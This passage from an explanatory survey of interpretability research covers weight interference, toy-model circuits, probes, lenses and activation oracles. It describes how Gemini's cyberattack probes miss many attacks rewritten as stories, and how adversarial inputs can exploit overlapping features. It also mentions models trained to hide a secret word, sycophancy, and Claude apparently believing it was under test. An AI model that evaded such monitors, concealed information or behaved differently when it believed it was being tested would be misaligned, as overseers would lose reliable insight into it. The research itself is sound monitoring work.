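Large weights do not always mislead. One feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights favour the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Its strongest negative weights suppress fragments of words in the Latin alphabet. These weights make sense and are also helpful. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights favour tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, although some harmful weights remain near the top.

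Large weights can also mislead when another path cancels them. One feature is active mainly on line breaks in blocks of code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, so a person who looked only at those weights would conclude that it tracks position. The attention path supplies position signals of nearly equal size and opposite sign, so the two contributions add up to a roughly constant amount. The feature relies on attention to detect code, and negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it inactive on those tokens.

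### How much is left after removing interference

If most virtual weights were interference, researchers could remove them and read what remained. Turner and colleagues tried this, deleting the least effective weights first. Removing 70 per cent of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1. The intact model has a loss of 3.38, and guessing evenly among all tokens gives 8.32. Deleting the smallest weights first raised the loss much more.

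However, 15 per cent of 331 million is still about 50 million weights. When the researchers cut the expanded model to 1 per cent, roughly the size of the original, its predictions became much worse.

The helpfulness measurements support the same conclusion. In the random sample, 47.6 per cent of weights had positive average helpfulness. Some of those averages could be positive by chance, but tens of per cent of the weights were still helpful when the researchers counted only statistically clear cases. If the sample is representative, a one-layer model has tens of millions of helpful virtual weights.

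Most of the virtual weights help very little. The researchers estimate that keeping 2.43 per cent of them would preserve 90 per cent of the summed positive helpfulness, and that keeping 13.6 per cent would preserve 99 per cent. The smaller share is about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as in the original model, though they might be easier to read. Selecting them would require measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million. The estimate also assumes that the effect of removing many weights equals the sum of the effects of removing each one, which may not hold for millions at once.

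The researchers doubt that a better score would solve this. They suspect the problem is the basis, the units in which they expressed the weights. Their model has separate entries for every token, so a simple rule such as "a token that ends a word leads to one that begins a word" requires a huge number of virtual weights. If the units were parts of speech or languages, the same rule might need only a few. Some of their transcoder's features were also polysemantic, and the four attention heads probably each performed several functions.

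This diagnosis is plausible but remains a conjecture, because nobody has yet found the better basis for this model. One alternative is to train a model with mostly zero weights from the start, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes. Another is parameter decomposition, although Turner and colleagues expect similar interference between the parts it produces.

### Why researchers turned to single prompts

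Most features are inactive on any given prompt, and a weight from an inactive feature contributes nothing. If 200 features out of ten million are active, about 40,000 pairs of features need to be considered rather than 100 trillion. Olah and colleagues report that avoiding interference weights was the main reason Anthropic developed attribution graphs, diagrams of how features influenced one another on one prompt.

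The approach works because overlapping features interfere only when they are active together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) therefore measures interference by the angle between two features and by how often and how strongly they are active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, many virtual weights went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active at the same time.

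An attribution graph, however, explains the model's behavior on only one prompt. On another prompt, different features are active and different weights matter. Even with a large collection of these graphs, researchers therefore can't be certain what the model will do with inputs nobody has tried.

One compromise is to keep the virtual weights but score each one by how often its two features are active together. This removes many meaningless connections but can hide important ones. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so the weight between them gets a score of zero. Turner and colleagues reduced this problem by calculating whether a feature would have become active without the weight. They say their scores would not scale well to the largest models, except perhaps for weights that lead straight to the logits.

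### Whether safety researchers can ignore interference

Olah and colleagues suggest that a general account of a large model's weights may depend on whether researchers can ignore interference weights, which would leave far fewer connections to understand. They think ignoring them is probably acceptable, at least roughly, for checking a model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They see interference as noise that training tolerates, and think the real weights contain what the model has learned. But they are not fully convinced, and their toy models don't test the claim.

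Ignoring interference is harder to justify when someone is trying to make the model misbehave. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains how small overlaps can add up. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.03, one of them at strength 1 adds only 0.03 to the target, but all 100 at that strength add 3. That could be enough to overcome the bias that normally keeps the target inactive, and later layers would treat the feature as present.

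Ordinary text rarely activates so many of the right features at once, but an attacker can design an input that does. Effectiveness and helpfulness are both averages over text like the model's training data, so a weight that such an attack depends on could score close to zero on both. Anyone testing a model's resistance to attack therefore can't discard a weight just because it does nothing on ordinary text.

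## What have toy models shown, and how far do they stand in for large ones?

Much of the evidence about superposition and interference comes from toy models, small networks trained on a simple or fully known task so that researchers can check how they work. Toy models can show that something is possible, such as storing five features in two dimensions, as in the pentagon example. Researchers can also test a method on a toy model, because they already know what the method should find. Finally, they can practise explaining a whole network, which nobody can yet do with a large one.

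### Modular addition

The best-known attempt to explain a network completely concerns modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that with a modulus of 12, 10 + 3 is 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers with a modulus of 113. Its dimensions imply about 226,000 weights. The training data contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. At first the network memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

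The researchers then worked out the algorithm from the weights. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113. The embedding matrix supplies the sines and cosines of the angles for a and b, and the attention and MLP layers combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

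cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

The output matrices then give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 is only one short of 113. But the network adds the scores at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, that wrong answer totals 1.4, while the right answer totals 5.

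Nobody could see this in single entries of the embedding matrix. The researchers had to apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. In that basis, only six frequencies in the embedding had a noticeable size, and the network used five of them. The matrix mapping the MLP's neurons to the logits was almost entirely a combination of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. So a change of basis can make a transformer's weights readable, at least in a network this simple.

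The researchers checked their explanation by removing parts of the logits. Removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent. They also found that the network had built the algorithm well before its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped, which could not be seen from the accuracy alone.

However, Nanda and colleagues point out that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that larger models use many more circuits to solve much harder tasks. The Fourier transform also happened to suit this task, and *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that it is specific to modular addition.

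### The clock and the pizza

Similar networks may solve the same problem differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained networks to add with a modulus of 59. They gave the name "clock" to the algorithm that Nanda's team had found, and described another that they called the "pizza". A pizza network also places the numbers around a circle, but it averages the points for the two numbers being added instead of adding their angles. The averages for all pairs with the same sum lie on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from that line.

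This method has a weakness, because the average of two opposite points is the centre itself. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the centre and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are different. The pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that equals 1 when a and b are the same and falls to 0 when they are opposite. A pizza network compensates for this by using several circles. One such network got 32.8 per cent of answers right when restricted to a single circle, compared with 91.4 per cent with three.

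The algorithm that emerged depended on the network's width and on how much its attention could vary with the input. Both algorithms reached perfect accuracy, so checking the answers could not have distinguished them. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their criterion for it. They left detailed analysis of the rest for later work.

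Other researchers dispute that the clock and the pizza are really different. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks follow one general strategy, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and the frequencies together pick out one. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's team had trained. They examined whole groups of neurons that share a frequency and found the same flat disc in both networks, the shape expected of a pizza network. After training hundreds more networks, they concluded that the clock, as Zhong's team described it, does not occur naturally.

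*A Toy Model of Universality* extended the algorithm to other mathematical operations, such as combining permutations. But McCracken and colleagues report that a later team found a different mechanism in networks trained on permutations under identical conditions.

Almost three years after Nanda's analysis, specialists were still arguing about a one-layer network. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail a description needs, since two programs can follow the same strategy but carry it out differently. Such detail can matter for debugging, because an explanation that left out the factor involving a − b would not show which inputs a pizza network is most likely to fail on.

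### Induction heads

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, were found in small language models that had attention layers but no MLPs. They rely on a head in an earlier layer, which adds information that changes the tokens' keys. If a text contains "Barack Obama" and later "Barack" again, the information added at "Obama" gives it a key that matches the query from the second "Barack", so the induction head attends to "Obama".

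The mechanism also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it does not rely on the model having memorised the phrase.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might be the main source of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what comes later. They had strong causal evidence for small attention-only models, but only correlational evidence for larger models with MLPs. Induction heads formed at the same point in training as in-context learning suddenly improved, but something else could have caused both.

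### AlgZoo

Nanda's team considered their network explained because their formulas closely reproduced its behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, applies a stricter standard to far smaller networks. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. The largest model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

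In the task that ARC has studied longest, a model must find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 4, 9, 6, the answer is the third position. The models for this task are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update the activations of a few neurons after each:

new h = ReLU(W_hh·h + W_hi·x)

Here x is the latest number and h is the list of activations, which all start at zero. After the last number, the model multiplies h by a third matrix, W_oh, to get a logit for each position.

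**Ten weights.** The smallest model that ARC discusses has two neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC first rescaled the neurons, which doesn't affect the output, so that W_hi became 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second. The other weights then turned out to be an imperfect version of a very simple design:

- W_hh has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1).
- W_oh has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

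Suppose this ideal model reads 3 and then 5. After the 3, its neurons hold 3 and 0, because the ReLU turns −3 into 0. When the 5 arrives, the first neuron gets −3 + 5 = 2 and the second gets 3 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0. The logits are 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the model correctly chooses the 3. If the numbers come in the opposite order, the neurons end at 0 and 2 and the model chooses the second position. The first neuron always ends with the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, and the second neuron with the amount by which the first exceeds the second, so the ideal model makes no mistakes.

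The trained model does make some mistakes, and ARC could work out how many from the weights. The possible pairs of inputs fall into six regions. Within each, the second logit minus the first equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the weights. In four of the regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to prove that the model always answers correctly. In the other two, the model would always answer correctly only if a₀ and a₁ were exactly equal, and they match only to within about one part in 2,048. The model therefore fails only when its two inputs are almost the same. The geometry gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured.

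ARC wants an explanation of a model to produce an estimate of the model's accuracy, deduced from its structure. The alternative is sampling, which means running the model on random inputs and counting the mistakes. ARC tests whether the deduced estimate is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. For the ten-weight model, a handful of operations gave an estimate about as accurate as one from tens of thousands of samples.

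ARC also has a harder test, called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, the coincidences checked as part of an explanation and those left unexplained. Checking whether a weight is positive or negative adds one bit. The explanation of the ten-weight model totals about 40 bits, of which 22 come from checking that a₀ and a₁ nearly match in two regions. ARC considers a model fully understood if this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model during training. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that condition.

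Checking every region soon becomes impossible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the depth of the computation. The 32-weight model has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5 per cent accurate. ARC used approximate symmetries in the model's weights to reduce the number of checks, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC is less certain that it fully understands this model.

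**432 weights.** The next model that ARC studied closely has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC could no longer check every region, so it looked for small groups of neurons that take almost no input from the rest. Neurons 2 and 4 form one such group. With their weights rounded to whole numbers, they compute

new N2 = ReLU(N2 + N4)

new N4 = ReLU(x − N2 − N4)

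Given the numbers 3, 1, 5 and 2, they behave as follows:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The sum is always the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number beat it. (If every number so far is negative, both neurons stay at zero.)

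Other neurons build on this pair. When the 2 arrives, neuron 6 subtracts it from the previous value of neuron 2, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. The 3 is the second-largest number in the sequence, and the largest if the 5 is left out. Neuron 6 always leaves out the number just before the latest one, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that.

ARC got this far by reading weights, but most of the 11 remaining neurons have denser connections. It also built a network by hand that computes the largest number with each position left out in turn. This network is 99 per cent accurate, but it needs 22 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained model's neurons to it. The errors from rounding also matter more in the more complicated neurons. ARC therefore has no good estimate of the trained model's accuracy, whereas testing the model on 10,000 random sequences would measure it to within about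 0.2 percentage points.

ARC challenged other researchers to produce an estimate that could compete with sampling. One respondent found a formula for the input that neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 receive from the previous step, based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula fitted closely (R² of 0.992, where 1 is perfect), but the respondent could only partly explain how the weights produce this pattern.

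Another reader found that disabling almost any neuron badly damaged the model's accuracy. They described the neurons' joint activity as moving along a spiral, where each point indicates a position in the sequence. ARC asked the reader to deduce these patterns from the weights instead of observing them, and to turn the argument into an estimate of accuracy. The reader then worked out which neurons are active at each step. This reduces several steps to a single matrix multiplication, but the reader was not sure that it met the challenge. ARC regards its own manual analysis as a warm-up and is working on algorithms to produce such estimates automatically.

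### Networks with known circuits

Nobody knows how AlgZoo's larger models work, so there is no known answer to check an explanation against. Other benchmarks provide one by building networks around a chosen circuit. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers released in 2023, converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can then check whether a method for finding circuits recovers the program. But compiled weights are much tidier than learned ones, so a method could succeed on them and still fail on an ordinary model. InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, reduces this problem by training networks to follow a known circuit, which makes their weights more realistic.

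Even so, a person chose the circuit, and training might not have found it without help. ARC's 22-neuron network and its trained 16-neuron network perform the same task, but a method that explained the 22-neuron network could easily fail on the trained one.

### Do toy results transfer?

The work on modular addition helped researchers find similar representations in real language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100. All three models represent numbers partly as positions on circles, as many of the toy networks do. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, and the models combine them with a straight line that represents the number's size. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the resulting shape a generalised helix.

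To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a sum and replaced the activation for the first number with the helix's approximation of the activation for a different number. At the most effective layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer for the substituted number by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 when they copied in the complete activation. The helix captured less of the effect when the model multiplied by 1.5, with increases of 5.2 and 7.9 respectively.

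Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the clock algorithm, although they traced it through individual components only in GPT-J. They also cite a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in which language models do arithmetic with heuristics stored in particular neurons. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right about the toy networks, the language models may resemble them more in representing numbers on circles than in the algorithm they use. The method also carried over only in part. Nanda's team could follow the computation through the weight matrices, while Kantamneni and Tegmark relied mainly on fitting curves to activations and testing the fits by substituting them for the activations.

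A toy model can therefore suggest what to look for in a large one, but explaining a toy model is weak evidence that the same approach will explain a large model. The modular addition network had one task with a known answer, and its weights became simple in a basis that mathematicians already used. A language model uses the same weights for a vast number of tasks, and nobody knows in advance which basis would make them simple.

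Failure on a tiny model is stronger evidence. If researchers can't fully explain 432 weights that perform a task they can describe in one sentence, they have little reason to expect the same methods to fully explain Llama 3 8B, which has over 18 million times as many. ARC adds that large language models can easily do AlgZoo's tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a large model completely should practically be able to understand these small models first.

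This argument has limits, because a small network is not simpler in every way. The 432-weight model seems to need nearly all its neurons, while engineers can remove a third of some language models' weights with little effect on average performance. A larger model might be able to learn a cleaner solution to the same task.

ARC's standard is also stricter than most debugging requires. Nanda's team explained a network with about 500 times as many weights by accepting good approximations, and a programmer can fix a faulty line without calculating the program's overall error rate. ARC's difficulty explaining the AlgZoo models is good evidence that current methods cannot explain a large model completely, but much weaker evidence that they cannot find the cause of a particular fault.

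## What can a probe read from activations?

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. Probes are the usual tool for finding out whether activations contain one particular piece of information. This is much easier than explaining how a whole network works, which is hard even when the network has only a few hundred weights.

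### Fitting a probe

To build a probe that detects French, a researcher would:

1. Collect texts in French and English and label each one.
2. Run the model on every text and record the activations at one layer, for example the residual stream at the last token.
3. Use most of the texts to fit a formula that turns the activations into a probability that the text is French.
4. Test the formula on the remaining texts, and then on different kinds of text, such as poetry or text messages.

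For a linear probe, the formula is

p = sigmoid(w·a + b)

Here, a is the list of activations, w is a list of the probe's own weights (one for each activation), and b is a single number. The product w·a is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any score into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50 per cent, 3 becomes 95 per cent and −3 becomes 5 per cent. Fitting the probe changes w and b but not the model's weights.

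Suppose the layer has only two activations. Three French texts produce (3, 1), (5, 3) and (7, 5), and three English texts produce (1, 1), (3, 3) and (5, 5). The first activation minus the second is always 2 for French and 0 for English. A probe with w = (3, −3) and b = −3 therefore gives every French text a score of 3 and every English text a score of −3. Further training would make the probabilities more extreme but leave the direction of w about the same.

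A simpler method is to subtract the average English activations, (3, 3), from the average French ones, (5, 3), which gives the direction (2, 0). This direction ignores the second activation, because that activation has the same average in both languages. With a cut-off halfway between the averages, the method gets two of the six texts wrong, the French one at (3, 1) and the English one at (5, 5). The fitted probe does better because it uses the second activation to cancel out something other than language that raises both activations, perhaps the length of the text.

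However, the difference of means better describes how French changes the activations. Adding (2, 0) to the three English texts' activations gives exactly the three French ones. Adding (1, −1), which follows the fitted direction, turns (1, 1) into (2, 0). The probe assigns the result a 95 per cent probability of being French, although no French text produced a similar activation. This is a reason for researchers who want to change activations, and not only read them, to prefer the difference of means.

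Either method takes less work than inspecting weights. A linear probe for the residual stream of Llama 3 8B has 4,097 numbers to fit, and the researcher does not have to interpret any of the model's 8 billion weights. The researcher needs a question and labelled examples, but does not need to know how the model computes the answer.

Some of the obstacles to reading weights also matter less for a probe. Rotating the residual stream would change every number in a, but rotating w the same way would leave w·a unchanged. Polysemantic neurons are less of a problem because the probe reads a direction across many neurons. Other features that overlap with that direction can still affect the probe's score.

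### Probes that monitor Gemini

A model produces its activations anyway, so a company can run a probe on every request with almost no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations at a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because many harmless requests look similar to harmful ones. For example, a student might ask how attackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax.

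The researchers tested the probes on kinds of data they had not used in training. Most of the probes were trained without very long prompts, but the tests included prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, with harmful requests hidden in code.

The basic linear probe scores each token and averages the scores. It missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of long ones. If a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 5 each, and the 900,000 tokens around it score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

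Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but gives a long prompt many more chances to cause a false alarm. The researchers selected a compromise for further experiments, which calculates a weighted average for each run of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed (%) | Long attacks missed (%) | Long harmless prompts flagged (%) | Overall error (%) |
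|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| Selected probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The overall error includes several other tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

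In the main table of results from Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both have lower overall errors than any probe, although the researchers write that one of their probes outperformed every language model they tried as a classifier. The probes' advantage is their cost, which is more than 10,000 times lower. When the researchers passed a request to Flash only if the probe was uncertain, which happened about 8 per cent of the time, the error was lower than for either method alone, but the uncertainty in these estimates is large.

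These results informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini. These probes do not catch every attack. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42 per cent of them.

Researchers can collect labelled lies to train a deception probe by instructing a model to lie, but the probe may learn to detect the instruction. To test whether it also recognises lies that nobody asked for, researchers need some other way of knowing when the model is lying.

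### Information the model does not use

A probe used as a monitor works equally well whether or not the model uses the information the probe reads, but for debugging it matters whether the model uses it. Suppose a model replies in English to a French question, and a probe correctly classifies the question as French from the activations. The fault could still be that later layers don't use this information. The probe might even be detecting the language from the words alone, since the residual stream starts with the token's embedding and a flexible enough classifier could learn a list of French words.

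Control tasks test for this kind of memorisation. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might be in group 3 and "run" in group 7. The same kind of probe is then trained to predict these labels. Because the groups are random, the model won't have learned them, so the probe can predict them only by memorising the labels of words it saw in its training. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 97 per cent accuracy but random groups with 95 per cent, the first result is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech. Researchers often prefer linear probes because they can memorise less than larger ones.

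A linear probe that passes a control task can still find information that the model never uses. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, therefore recommends following a probe with a causal test. One such test is to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. In the earlier example, a researcher could add (2, 0) to the activations for an English text and check whether the model continues it in French.

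### Reading activations as words

A probe answers only the question that someone trained it to answer. The logit lens, which Zhang and colleagues credit to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in 2020, needs neither a question nor labels. It takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last:

softmax(W_U·a)

The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the most probable tokens suggest what the activations represent at that point. The logit lens works best in late layers. Earlier layers represent information differently, so the unembedding matrix often gives meaningless results there.

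Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measure how a small change to each number in the residual stream affects each number in the final layer, at the same token and later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, J, and calculate

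softmax(W_U·norm(J·a))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before the unembedding. The top tokens are words that the activations tend to make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. An older alternative, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tended to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer.

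The Jacobian lens often reveals those steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list in successively later layers. When researchers asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions of this kind, similar swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

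The same study gives an example of information that a model represents but does not use in every task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages, each with several tasks. When a passage was in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens at about the same rate whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or notice a sentence in another language. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed the foreign sentence. Someone relying only on the readout would have thought that "Spanish" had the same role in all four tasks.

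A blank readout also doesn't prove that information is missing. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no line lengths. They appeared only when the researchers asked the model for the length or for something that depended on it.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested probes made from differences of means. For an unstated step such as "China", they averaged the activations over prompts that implied China and subtracted the average for all the concepts tested. They then split this direction into a part made from at most 25 of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder worked in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the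 researchers prevented the swap from altering the word part in later layers. Most of each probe's direction therefore had little direct effect on the answer.

The researchers compare the word directions to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for conscious thought, but take no position on whether the models have experiences. The lens gives mostly unreadable results in the first third of the model, and its basic version covers only concepts that are single tokens.

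### Models that describe activations

A list of words may not explain much about a complicated situation. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained language models to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will examine. The researchers put placeholder tokens in its prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, they add the recorded activations to the residual stream at the placeholders, scaled to match its size there:

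new h = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation, v is the recorded one, and the vertical bars denote length.

The training set had about a million examples. They included questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks in which the oracle had to predict the words before or after the recorded activations. Training took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor for an 8-billion-weight model.

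The oracles could then answer some questions unlike those in their training. In one test, the examined models had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. An oracle that read the activations for a whole prompt named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals.

That is still wrong about four times in five, and an oracle's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle often guesses, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that many answers were too vague to be proved wrong, and that oracles confidently invented details when pressed for specifics.

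Some correct answers are also misleading. An oracle may reconstruct the nearby text from the activations and base its answer on that text, a problem known as text inversion. If someone could reach the same answer by reading the prompt, the oracle has revealed nothing new about the model.

Asking about facts that the text doesn't contain can rule out text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, then gave the models only a person's name and asked an oracle for details such as that person's favourite food. Oracles for three open models answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered correctly 35 per cent of the time. The oracles were therefore reading information that wasn't in the prompt, but not reliably.

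Another check is to give the text to an ordinary language model and see whether it does as well. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, where the question was why a model was about to change course partway through its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with activations from only the last token and 2.10 with activations from the last 50. The examined model itself scored lower than 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text.

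Bauer and colleagues also argue that researchers have underestimated oracles by scoring them badly. On a test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right half the time, no better than chance. But some oracles answer "no" to almost everything, so the researchers compared how strongly the oracle favoured "yes" over "no" for different examples. By this measure, it ranked a sycophantic example above a non-sycophantic one 83 per cent of the time.

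The team also trained better oracles by using new data, supplying activations from several layers at once, and adding them to the residual stream more strongly. Together, the changes raised the score on the team's own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The largest single gain, from 0.244 to 0.310, came from replacing the questions about a model's instructions with questions about what it would write next in its reasoning. The new questions were chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. The improved oracles still often produce made-up information. On narrow questions, they did not outperform a simple linear probe, even after extra training on the task.

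Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly can filter out some invented answers. In a version of the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. Bauer and colleagues then asked ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight attempts agreed. Of the answers they kept, 94.3 per cent were right, but only 19.4 per cent of cases produced one. Repetition helps filter out random guesses, but not an invented answer that the oracle gives every time.

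### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces natural language autoencoders, which check their descriptions of activations during training. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, so they don't need labelled examples of correct descriptions.

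A close match is evidence that the description as a whole contains information about the activation, but it doesn't prove that each statement in the description is true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of a description that wrongly listed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is much harder to catch because an activation contains no transcript of the reasoning.

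For 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the method's descriptions suggested that Claude believed it was being tested, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. If the method invented this suspicion at random, the two rates should be similar. But test problems also look different from real conversations, so the descriptions could partly reflect the text rather than a belief that Claude was being tested.

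The method also takes a lot of compute because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, which rules out using it on every token of a long conversation. Anthropic's researchers look for general themes in the descriptions instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm their findings by other methods before trusting them.

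## What do ablation and patching show about causes?

A probe alone can't show whether a model uses the information the probe detects. To find out what causes an output, researchers change something inside the model and see whether the output changes.

Ablation removes a component or replaces its value with a neutral one. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Neither method requires the researcher to know what any weight means, even when the intervention is equivalent to changing weights. For example, replacing an attention head's output with zeros has the same effect as setting every weight in its W_O matrix to zero.

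### Three kinds of ablation

Later layers still need a number to compute with, so a researcher who removes a component's output has to choose a replacement.

- **Zero ablation** uses zero. It shows what the model does when the component adds nothing.
- **Mean ablation** uses the component's average output over a dataset. It shows whether the model depends on how that output varies from one input to another.
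- **Resample ablation** uses the component's output on a different input. It shows whether the model needs the information that the component took from this particular input.

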